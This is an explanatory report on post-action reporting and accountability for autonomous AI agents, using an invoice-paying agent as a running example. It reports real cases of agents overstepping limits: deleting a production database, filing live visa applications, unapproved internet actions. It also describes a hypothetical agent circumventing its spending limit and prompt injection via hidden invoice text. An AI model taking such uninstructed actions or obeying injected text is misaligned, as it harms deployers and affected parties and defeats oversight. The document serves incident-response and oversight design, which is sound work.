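# Reporting after autonomous AI actions: triggers, records, recipients and accountability

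## Why report after an AI system has acted

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools (such as a web browser, a code editor or a bank's payment interface), with little or no approval of each step. People who rely on agents often learn what an agent did only from a post-action report. This is an account that someone gives afterwards to a person or body entitled to question it. Governments have begun to take an interest in these reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a process for AI laboratories to report incidents to the federal government.

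### Before, during and after

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. Around midnight, the agent opens the day's 400 invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and sends the money. One invoice gives new bank details for a long-standing supplier. The details are false, and the agent pays £48,000 to a fraudster.

The company's finance manager could have stepped in at three points. Before the payment left, she could have read the invoice and released the money herself. While the agent was working, she could have paused the run if she had received an alert about the changed bank details and had a way to pause it. Or she can read a report the next morning, notice a payment to an account the company has never paid before, and call the bank.

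Approval gives the manager the most protection, but it is the first safeguard to become impractical. At two minutes each, 400 invoices take more than thirteen hours to read, and a company that spends that long every day checking its agent gains little from having one. People also approve less carefully the more often they have to do it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval produces habit, fatigue and superficial consent. Intervention is too slow, because the payment takes a few seconds and the manager is asleep.

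Longer tasks have more steps to approve, and faster tasks leave less time to step in. People still have to check the agent's work, but they do more of it after the agent has acted. Companies are also giving agents more tasks, which makes these problems worse. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is more valuable the less people have to watch it, but the less they watch, the more depends on the permissions, records and means of repair around it.

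*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages for giving agents more autonomy. Agents first only recommend, then plan and work jointly with people, then carry out limited tasks alone under human review, and finally work more freely within fixed policies and leave an auditable record. Under this framework, a company should move an agent to the next stage once the agent has proved reliable. That seems sensible, but the paper illustrates the framework with a customer-service email agent and gives no data on whether companies that follow it have fewer accidents.

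Prior approval is still useful for some actions. Shi and DiFranzo want human attention just before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the person who started the agent. For the invoice agent, that might mean a person approves every payment to a new bank account and no others. If three of the 400 invoices fall under that rule, the manager spends six minutes reading them, and a report covers the other 397.

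### What separates an account from a record

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens follows other scholars in tracing the idea to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to decide whether a given arrangement qualifies. Under his definition, a person or organisation (the actor) is accountable to somebody else (the forum) if the actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and consequences may follow for the actor.

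The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely passing on information. The forum need not be able to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen cannot, and leave that to a parliament or minister who can. Nor does every case have to end in a penalty. People also use "accountable" to praise officials who behave openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this virtue from the mechanism by which a forum holds an actor to account, and reporting duties belong to the mechanism.

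Suppose the invoice agent produces an action log, the time-stamped machine record of its inputs, tool calls and results, and the company keeps the log on a server where nobody opens it. However complete the log is, it meets no part of Bovens's definition. There is no forum, because nobody receives the log, and nobody has to explain anything. The entry for the £48,000 contains a time, an amount and an account number, with no justification. It also describes the behaviour of software, while Bovens is concerned with the conduct of the people who would have to answer for it. Nobody asks who allowed the agent to accept changed bank details or why, nobody passes judgement on the payment, and nobody faces a consequence.

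In this example, the actor who answers for the invoice agent is the deployer (the organisation or person that puts the AI system to work on a task) or the developer (the organisation that trains the model), and usually a named person inside one of them. A fine or a dismissal would not penalise the agent itself.

Writing on AI agents often blurs the difference between keeping records of actions and answering to someone for them. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, define accountability as the requirement that an agent's decisions and actions remain attributable and explainable, and they support it with journals of what the agent did and why. Those journals would be very useful to an auditor, but a company could keep fully attributable records without ever answering to anybody.

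Shi and DiFranzo, who build on Bovens, tried to measure how common the gap is. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, and noted which functions each one made clear. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40 documents and the monitoring of its actions in 37. Only 6 made clear when a person or a policy could stop the agent, 4 whether whoever checked the result was independent of the agent, 2 how anyone could recover from a wrong action, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. The sample is not representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may well have controls they do not publish. Still, the large difference between 37 and 1 suggests that the public literature covers recording what agents do much more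 thoroughly than arranging for anyone to answer for it.

### Routine reports, incident reports and who raises the alarm

A routine report is due for every action of a given type or at regular intervals, whether or not anything went wrong. The finance manager's morning list of payments is an example. An incident report is due only after a defined event, such as a payment to the wrong account. Another such event, from US federal guidance of October 2026, is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set.

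Political scientists have argued over a similar choice since the 1980s. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, give reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings as examples. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the standing to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do the work of monitoring. A Congress that seems to be doing nothing may therefore still control its agencies.

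A manager can oversee an AI agent by checking twenty of the 400 payments in each morning's routine report against the invoices, which is a patrol, or by waiting for a supplier to ring about a problem, which is a fire alarm. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that direct monitoring, such as a patrol, uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. A manager who rechecked all 400 payments would have taken the job back from the agent.

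Oversight by "fire alarm", in which affected people report problems, takes an overseer little effort, but the errors it reveals depend on who is in a position to complain. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review a model by Prendergast in which a public agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants them one by mistake, as students do with unexpectedly low and high grades. A supplier underpaid by £500 would presumably complain too, but one who received the same payment twice might not. A company that relied on complaints to check an AI system's payments would therefore find its underpayments and miss its overpayments, which are the ones that cost it money. Cameron and Gordon also describe the opposite problem, in which someone complains about minor matters so often that the overseer stops listening. Bawn (1994),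 in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that people who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible.

An incident report is a slightly unusual kind of fire alarm because the actor has to report its own conduct. Lupia and McCubbins count an agency's own report as a fire alarm, but they warn that the agency, which knows more than anyone else, may not want to disclose what it knows.

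Even an honest company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, that Anthropic detected it in late September, and that the police heard of it in early October. For most of that time, a rule requiring incident reports would have produced no report. Under such a rule, the absence of a report can mean that all went well or that nobody looked. If reports are routine, the recipient knows when one is missing and can inspect those that arrive. This seems a good reason to have some routine oversight even where the incident rules are strict, though a routine report that nobody samples is no better than a log left on the server.

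### What people can do with a report

The first reason to report is to establish who is responsible. Lupia and McCubbins ask when delegating a task amounts to abdicating it. They argue that someone who knows too little to tell good work from bad has abdicated, even if she can still reward and punish. After the £48,000 payment, the company's directors can discipline the finance manager, sue the software vendor or change the bank, but without an account of what happened they would be guessing. A report could show whether the manager switched off the check on changed bank details in March or a vendor's update removed it overnight, so the directors would know whom to question.

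Repairing the harm depends on the report reaching the right people. The bank may be able to stop the payment if it is told in time, and the real supplier is still owed £48,000. The supplier is an affected party, meaning a person or organisation other than the developer or deployer whose systems, money, rights or safety were affected by the action. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator can have a complete technical trace of an action while the affected person has not been told about it, has no way to identify it and has nowhere to ask for a correction.

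Other organisations can also learn from a report if they can see it. Bovens counts this among the main purposes of accountability. When an actor explains itself in public, others in a similar position learn what people expect of them and what does not work. Hoefer's main example is Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. None of the applications went through. Any developer that tests agents on imitation websites can now check whether its own agents would do the same. As Hoefer says, events that look like flukes on their own start to reveal patterns when they are collected.

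The final reason to report is deterrence, where it matters that the actor is a person or a company. Bovens notes that people who expect a forum to criticize them change their behavior beforehand. A finance manager who knows she will have to explain any payment to a new account is likely to think harder before she lets the agent make one.

These uses partly conflict. Hoefer points out that the most instructive report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would like to read. The prospect of consequences makes people careful, but it also gives them a reason to write less down.

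### Irreversible acts and blame without control

A report can prompt someone to undo an AI system's action, but many actions can be undone only partly or not at all. Shi and DiFranzo note that a programmer can restore a code repository to yesterday's state, while a message the agent sent remains public. If a fraudster has already emptied an account, a report the next morning can only support an insurance claim and a change to the settings. For irreversible actions, reporting afterwards is no substitute for requiring approval or having a working way to stop the system, and a company that treats it as one has decided to accept the losses.

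The other objection is about fairness. Suppose the finance manager signs a monthly statement that she has reviewed the agent's 12,000 or so payments. She has read perhaps a few hundred, she did not choose the software, and she cannot halt a run once it has started. When the £48,000 goes missing, her name is on the form. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest the machine absorbs the blame, despite having little control over what it did, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. A reporting duty could easily make this worse, because it creates a signed record that can be used to blame that person.

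Bovens described a version of this problem in large public organisations, where so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. One common solution is to let the person at the top take all the blame. Bovens thinks it morally better to judge each person on their actual contribution, whatever their formal position.

For agents, that suggests two conditions for holding a named person responsible. She must have authorised this kind of action in advance, knowing roughly what she was authorising, and she must have had a working way to stop it. A company can appear to meet the second condition without doing so, for example by putting a pause button on the phone of someone who is asleep. Shi and DiFranzo ask for a defined limit to the agent's authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk, an independent basis for the person's judgement, and a stop that takes effect.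 The company could largely meet these requirements by having the agent hold every payment to a new account until ten in the morning and giving the manager a phone number for the supplier that did not come from the invoice. If she then lets the £48,000 payment go through without ringing the supplier, it is fair to ask her why.

When no individual meets both conditions, the organisation can still be held accountable. Bovens describes a corporate form of accountability, in which the forum questions the organisation as a whole and does not have to work out which official did what. Individuals can then hide behind the organisation. But somebody decided to run the agent at night with no means of stopping it, and a forum can ask about that decision as it can about any other conduct.

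## Which actions must be reported

A forum can only question conduct it hears about, so every reporting duty needs a trigger, meaning a condition that makes a report due. The company with the invoice agent could ask for a report on every payment above £10,000, every departure from the agent's instructions, every near miss or every loss, or on the last day of each month, whatever has happened. Companies have not agreed on which triggers to use. According to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a security conference in 2026 that there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

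### Actions on a list

A company can list types of action, such as payments above a limit, deletions and messages to outsiders, and require a report on every one. The £48,000 payment to the fraudster would then have appeared in the next morning's report, alongside the genuine payments above £10,000. Nobody has to notice anything wrong, because software only has to compare the amount with the limit. The payment system should make that comparison rather than the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misdescribe what it did.

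A list of reportable actions also avoids arguments about whether the agent had permission. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* relays the chief executive's claim that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them. People could argue over whether an agent with that permission broke its instructions, but it clearly deleted something, which is enough to require a report if deletions are on the list. A report would not have restored the database, but if the agent had made smaller deletions in earlier weeks, reports of them might have shown PocketOS that nobody was confirming them.

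A list misses any action that nobody thought of when writing it. A fraudster who asks for £9,900 stays below the limit, and so does an agent that splits a £15,000 invoice into two payments, whatever its reason.

Lengthening the list of reportable actions can produce more reports than people can reasonably review. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes research by BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, in which coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, starting from some 132,000 requests. At that rate, a company that reported every command would produce about 46,000 entries a day, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would occupy sixteen people full time. Most entries would presumably record routine actions, such as listing the files in a folder.

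### Departures from instructions

Another kind of trigger is an action that nobody told the agent to take. The US government took this approach on 16 October 2026, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The term "super intelligence" in the title partly reflects a recent executive order, which directs federal agencies to use that term, or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

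A law firm's summary in the National Law Review sets out three definitions:

- A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions, and these compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.
- A **near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.
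- An action is **uninstructed** if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

Suppose the invoice agent reaches its daily spending limit and opens a second bank account to keep paying. Nobody told it to do this, the action is significant, and it defeats a control, so it is a control incident even if every supplier receives the right amount. The word "implicitly" matters because no manager would think to write down that an invoice agent must not open bank accounts.

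On a natural reading of the definition, the £48,000 payment is not a control incident, even though it was the agent's most expensive mistake. The agent's instructions were to match invoices to purchase orders and pay them, and it stayed within that task when it accepted a false account number. A trigger of this kind therefore misses damage that an agent causes while following its instructions, although it covers harmless breaches of the agent's limits.

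The agencies wanted to distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which have their own definition in US law. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. The agencies also give examples of control incidents that don't involve hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders without permission or making unauthorised payments.

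The operator has to notice when an agent departs from its instructions, because outsiders rarely know what those instructions were. Someone therefore has to set the limits before the agent starts. Under the guidance, operators define each agent's security boundary and the scope of its actions, then monitor for anything outside them. They can also plant "canaries", decoys such as a fake password that an agent would access only if it had exceeded its limits.

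### The ten practices

The agencies grouped their ten practices into five stages, most of which concern what an operator does before it has anything to report.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Give agents only the access they need; build ways to stop them quickly; run drills; open a channel for reports from outsiders; assess the risks before a run starts |
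| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Watch the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network; keep agents away from monitors and logs; attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Shut down undesired activity | Preserve logs, model weights and rejected tool calls; have people verify key facts; pause similar agents; revoke credentials the agent obtained |
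| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it; record what risk remains |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those who were not its final target; meet legal duties; share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA |

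One instruction in the preparation stage is that operators should build their controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. If that expectation is right, agents will regularly depart from instructions during testing, and a developer that reports no departures has probably not looked for them carefully.

In voluntary reports to government, organisations should focus on which unsanctioned actions the agent took and why, not only on which systems it compromised. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should also disclose incidents publicly as early as feasible, where appropriate.

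The document is voluntary, and the agencies state that it is not legal or compliance guidance. It reminds organisations of their reporting duties under other laws but adds none. A developer therefore need not report a control incident to the government if it involves no cybersecurity breach and no other law requires a report. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. This seems plausible, though a law firm has some interest in making a voluntary document sound urgent.

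The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. CISA's description, which The Vanguard USA quotes, narrows this further, to "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that the public cannot use. The practices may also apply to deployers, so the company with the invoice agent can borrow from them. In May, CISA (2026) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already issued separate guidance for deployers on adopting agents carefully.

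An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the ten practices leave out the people who get hurt. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and by his own tally the true number is above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of these outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time. The criticism is slightly unfair, since practice 8 tells developers to notify these outsiders. But a hospital or a government office would find little in the ten practices about what to do when somebody else's agent reaches its systems.

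### When someone tricks the agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a fraudster might add a line of white text to an invoice, invisible to a person, that instructs the agent to raise its own spending limit and pay at once. If the agent obeys, it defeats one of the company's controls against the company's wishes. Under the October guidance this is still not a control incident, because the instruction came from an adversarial source and the action therefore counts as instructed. The agencies apply the same treatment to actions that result from an intentionally backdoored model, which is one that someone has secretly built to misbehave on a signal.

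This distinction is reasonable because the agencies want to learn whether agents depart from their mandates by themselves, which matters for how developers train and contain them. An agent that follows injected instructions has a different fault, vulnerability to manipulation, which calls for different repairs, such as filtering what the agent reads or finding the attacker. If developers reported both kinds of incident together, a rise in reports could mean that models had become harder to control or only that attacks had increased.

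Companies may still need to report a prompt injection despite the exclusion. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides from May. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The second covers harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. Under this scheme, the fraudster's white text belongs with cybersecurity incidents, for which companies already have procedures and, in some cases, legal duties.

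However, the affected party is harmed whether the agent broke the limit on its own or a hidden sentence prompted it to. The supplier is still owed its money, and in both cases it needs much the same information: what happened, how much is missing and whom to call.

The exclusion is also difficult to apply when a company must decide whether to report. BeyondTrust's expert, whose article Lebanon24 summarises, objects that the agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident. Investigators have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. Suppose the log shows that the agent raised its own limit at 00:14, after reading 200 invoices, one of which may contain white text. Running the agent again may not settle the matter, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that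 participants at a NIST workshop in May raised this problem.

The exclusion could also create a bad incentive. Agents read so much text that a developer that wanted to avoid reporting a control incident could often find a sentence to blame for it. This matters little while reporting is voluntary, because such a developer can stay silent anyway, but it would matter a good deal if a legislature copied the definition into a binding rule.

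The number of cases the exclusion removes is unclear. Porter of Gartner predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies rather than malicious attacks. Prompt injection would then account for a minority of them, but his figure is a forecast and also includes cases where people share information too freely.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, used a single heading, "AI Incident", for both intentional attacks such as backdoors and unintentional failures such as unauthorised decisions. A reporting rule could do the same and make the cause a field on the form. The company would report that the agent had defeated a control, tell the supplier, and enter the cause as "prompt injection", "agent's own departure" or "not yet known". The agencies receiving the reports could still sort them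 by cause, and companies would not have to identify the cause before reporting.

NIST may yet settle how the two categories fit together. In Internal Report 8621, its summary of the May workshop with more than 400 participants, it announced plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. NIST last revised that guidance in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Prompt injection would presumably go into Part A and an agent's own departures into Part B. NIST also plans to look at what AI incident reports need to contain and how organisations share them. That work might include a common form, since workshop participants asked for common reporting formats and consistent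 terms to classify incidents. The report sets no deadlines and Part B is only under consideration, so for now the October practices are the more developed half of the scheme.

### Near misses

Safety engineers have long collected reports of near misses. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), in a study for the US Department of Defense, define these as events that could have had serious consequences for people or property but had few or none. Near misses and accidents may have the same precursors, so an organisation that studies near misses can find those precursors without waiting for an accident.

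The October guidance uses "near miss" slightly differently. Nana and colleagues measure how close an event came to causing harm, while the agencies measure how close it came to being a control incident. If the invoice agent opens a second bank account and pays everyone correctly, that is a near miss in the ordinary safety sense, but the agencies count it as a full control incident. They would count it as a near miss if, for example, the agent applied for the account and the bank refused. A contract that requires a vendor to report "near misses" without saying which kind will probably lead to a dispute.

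Near misses are also hard to notice, because someone has to recognise that an incident almost happened. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real) found it unclear what counts as a near miss in cybersecurity and proposed four categories, which depend partly on whether a person or a system intervened. This distinction is useful for agents. If the bank's software refuses the application, a program can find the refusal in a log, provided the company keeps records of rejected actions, as the October guidance recommends. If the finance manager happens to notice a strange payment and cancels it, she may be the only person who knows. She then has to report a loss that never occurred, and possibly a setting she got wrong.

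Sometimes no single party sees the whole near miss. A developer can see what its agent tried to do, but a TechRadar contributor points out that only the business receiving the agent's calls can see what they did. He therefore wants deployers to publish their own near misses.

In the chemical industry, near misses can include conditions that few people would call close calls. *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists an out-of-date operating procedure, a badly calibrated instrument and a pallet of raw materials that has sat on the dock for several days. The equivalents for the invoice agent might be an old list of approved suppliers or a log with an hour missing. To limit the workload, AIChE says that companies must report, collect and analyse near misses but need not investigate each one. A two-line report about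 an outdated supplier list takes little time to write, and twenty of them in a month suggest that nobody is maintaining the list.

### Actual harm

Most people would think of harm first as a trigger for reporting. A harm trigger covers the £48,000 payment, which the rule about departures from instructions misses, and readers don't have to go through reports on the thousands of payments that went well. It also gives the company little room to argue that the matter was trivial. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident is based on harm, and they suggest that a rule could cover only certain kinds, such as harm to national security and public safety. Businesses would also have incidents to report under a harm trigger. IT Brew cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident with consequences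 such as exposed data, disrupted operations and financial losses.

The person who notices the harm is often outside the company. In a payment fraud, for example, the company learns of the fraud when the real supplier complains that its money has not arrived. If the affected party does not know that it has lost anything, or that an agent was involved, reporting may never be triggered.

A harm-based rule also leaves out unauthorised actions that cause no harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, put agents through 122 test runs. In 10 of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had approved. The Institute found no resulting harm, so a duty to report only harm would have produced no reports. A duty to report significant departures from instructions could have produced up to 10 reports, or up to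 19 if each action needed its own.

These numbers don't measure how often deployed products fail, because the testers turned the agents' safeguards off and allowed them to use the internet, so the agents did not have to break out of anything to reach it. A deployed product with its safeguards on might do far better. The tests do show that agents can act outside their instructions on other people's systems and leave no damage that anyone finds. A developer would want to know about such actions early, because a later one might empty a bank account.

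A finding of no harm also depends on who looked and where. Someone who receives a strange form or message may just delete it. If the agent's departure from expected behavior triggers a report, the developer gets a log and a time, and can then ask the recipient whether anything happened.

### The end of a period

The date triggers a weekly or monthly report, so nobody has to notice an event first. As the previous section explained, the recipient can also tell when a report is missing.

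Periodic reports are useful for catching small errors that repeat. Suppose the invoice agent makes forty duplicate payments of £80 to one supplier in a month. No single payment reaches the £10,000 limit, and a loss of £80 would probably fall below any sensible threshold for harm, but the company has lost £3,200. A monthly report that lists payments with the same supplier and amount would show the duplicates, while one that gives only the month's total would not, so the company has to choose the report's contents with care.

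They also supply the total needed to calculate an incident rate. Lebanon24 mentions that one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. Without the number of evaluations, a reader could not tell whether six was alarming. The tally of more than 80 incidents in TechRadar lacks such a total, so it could reflect either agents that often misbehave or a very large number of tests with a few bad results.

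Periodic reporting causes delay. If a fraud happens on the second of the month and the report arrives on the thirtieth, the bank can do very little. Periodic reports are therefore unsuitable for any problem that a prompt phone call could still fix.

### Too many reports or too few

The table below shows how four of the triggers apply to the invoice agent, assuming that the company has listed payments above £10,000 and counts a loss above £1,000 as harm.

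| What the agent does | Listed action | Departure from instructions | Near miss | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a genuine invoice for £60,000 | Report | – | – | – |
| Pays £48,000 to a fraudster who supplied false bank details | Report | – | – | Report |
| Opens a second bank account to get around its daily limit, then makes small, correct payments | – | Report | – | – |
| Applies for a second account and the bank refuses | – | – | Report | – |
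| Pays the same £80 bill twice, forty times in a month | – | – | – | – |

Only the monthly report would catch the event in the last row. A company needs several triggers to learn about every bad event in the table, and if it includes the list, it will also receive reports of many genuine £60,000 invoices.

Broad triggers make serious incidents easier to miss. If a company sends a manager a report on each of the 600 payments a month that exceed £10,000, and one of them is fraudulent, she has to stay alert through 599 routine reports. She will probably start to skim. The company can then have proof that it reported the fraud to her even though she never read the report.

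Narrow triggers give recipients less to read, but they hide patterns. Someone who receives one report of real harm a year will treat it as a fluke, perhaps correctly. She cannot know that the agent applied for a second bank account eleven times before a bank approved it. A government office that hears only of disasters cannot tell whether several developers' agents have been straying onto live websites during tests, as happened with the visa forms.

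Companies would do best to set broad triggers for collecting reports and narrow ones for sending them to a person immediately. Software can write reports on listed actions and rejected attempts, and store them in searchable form, at almost no cost, but people have limited time to read them. The narrow triggers could include actual losses, departures from instructions and any action that the company cannot reverse. A later section covers how to sample the rest.

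Collecting records broadly can conflict with protecting sensitive information. MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop saw this conflict in keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators. Archiving every message that an agent sends to outsiders also means keeping their replies. Still, a company can narrow triggers that prove too wide and delete what it does not need, but if its triggers were too narrow, it may have no record of the earlier attempts.

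## The action log beneath a report

Every trigger for a report depends on a record called the action log. Software can compare a payment with a £10,000 limit, or find an application that the bank refused, only if another program stored the payment or refusal at the time. Whoever writes a post-action report also works from this log. Engineers call a system auditable when authorised people can use such records to reconstruct what it did and verify their reconstruction.

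### One payment, step by step

The language model inside an agent cannot send money. It can only produce text, and the harness (the software that runs the agent) turns some of that text into actions. When the invoice agent pays the fraudster, roughly the following happens:

1. The model reads the invoice and produces a request to use the payment tool, with an amount of £48,000, an account number and a reference.
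2. The harness checks that the agent may use this tool and gives the request an identifier.
3. A logging program stores the request and the time, before anything leaves the company.
4. The harness sends the request to the bank, using the agent's credentials.
5. The bank makes or refuses the payment, adds an entry to its own records and sends back a response.
6. The logging program stores the response under the same identifier. The harness passes the response to the model, which moves on to the next invoice.

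The log has two entries for one payment, a request and a response, in case the system crashes between steps 4 and 6. After such a crash, the company would find a request without a response and know to ask the bank whether the money left. If the program wrote only a single entry at the end, the log would have no record of the payment after the crash.

The entries also have to make sense to a person. Operating systems already keep detailed logs, but as Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History*, Linux's audit system records that a program opened or wrote to a file, but not which agent did it or for what task. Similarly, a web-browsing agent's log entry that records a click on a certain region of a page is little use to an investigator who needs to know that the agent clicked "Approve".

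### What nobody can rebuild later

The bank will still have the amount and the account number next year, but the agent's context, which is all the text available to the model when it decides what to do, can disappear within seconds. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) warns that manipulated context may exist only before or during the action, so it recommends that companies store the full context in a tamper-proof form.

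Their paper lists what investigators need after an attack on an agent, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. The table applies the main items to the £48,000 payment, with some invented details.

| What to record | In this case | Why it is hard to recover later |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising person | The finance manager, who switched off the check on changed bank details in March | A settings page may show only the current setting |
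| Instruction and context | "Match each invoice to a purchase order and pay it", plus the full text of the invoice | Someone may edit the instruction or replace the document |
| Versions | The exact versions of the model, the harness and the payment tool | Vendors update and withdraw them |
| Parameters | The amount, account number and reference | The bank never sees requests that the harness blocked |
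| Result | The bank's acceptance and transaction number | The agent's own summary may omit or garble it |
| Memory | A note reading "supplier has new bank details", which the agent saved on Monday and read on Thursday | The agent can overwrite its notes |
| Delegation | A second agent, which the first one asked to check the account number | A temporary agent may vanish when its task ends |
| Identity | The agent's own login, not the manager's | If they share a login, nobody can tell them apart |

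The memory entry is easy to overlook. If a fraudster's email on Monday caused the agent to save the false note, a log of Thursday's run alone would make the payment look like a simple mistake.

Pustozerova and colleagues also want the log to separate what an agent could do from what it did. A company might have a policy that a person approves every new account, while the agent ran all night without approval. An investigator needs to know both. The experts would also save the model's reasoning text, which can help reveal an attack but is unreliable evidence of why the agent acted.

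The list includes the authentication tokens that an agent uses to log in to other systems. A company should store an identifier for each token instead of the token itself, since anyone who read the log could otherwise use the token to make payments.

The list is expert opinion. The paper does not test whether investigators solve more cases with all of these fields than with half of them, and it does not specify which fields should be mandatory.

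### How a hash chain exposes a change

After the £48,000 disappears, somebody at the company may be tempted to edit the log. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such edits. It relies on a hash function, which takes a record of any length and returns a short, fixed-length number called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

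In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash of its own record combined with the previous entry's hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored in entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash stored in the entry before it. SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in pounds, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 0.

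| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after the edit | Hash the auditor recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,200 | 203 | £1,200 | 203 |
| 2 | £48,000 | 568 | £4,800 | 239 |
| 3 | £310 | 298 | £310 | 986 |

For the second entry, 7 × 203 + 48,000 = 49,421, which leaves a remainder of 568. If someone changes the payment to £4,800, an auditor who recomputes the hash gets 239 instead of the logged 568 and knows that something is wrong.

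The editor could replace 568 with 239. But the third hash depends on the second, so the auditor now gets 986 for an entry that contains 298. The editor can replace 298 as well, and continue to the end of the log. A computer does this quickly even for a long log, and every hash in the resulting chain is correct.

To catch this editor, the auditor needs a copy of the last hash from before the edit. If the company emails 298 to its auditor as soon as the night's run ends, the auditor will know that a log later ending in 986 has been changed. The auditor can also use the copy to detect whether someone has deleted the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

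(The toy function would be useless in practice. A payment of £48,997 also gives 568, so an editor could pick that amount and leave every hash alone.)

### Finding one record among a million

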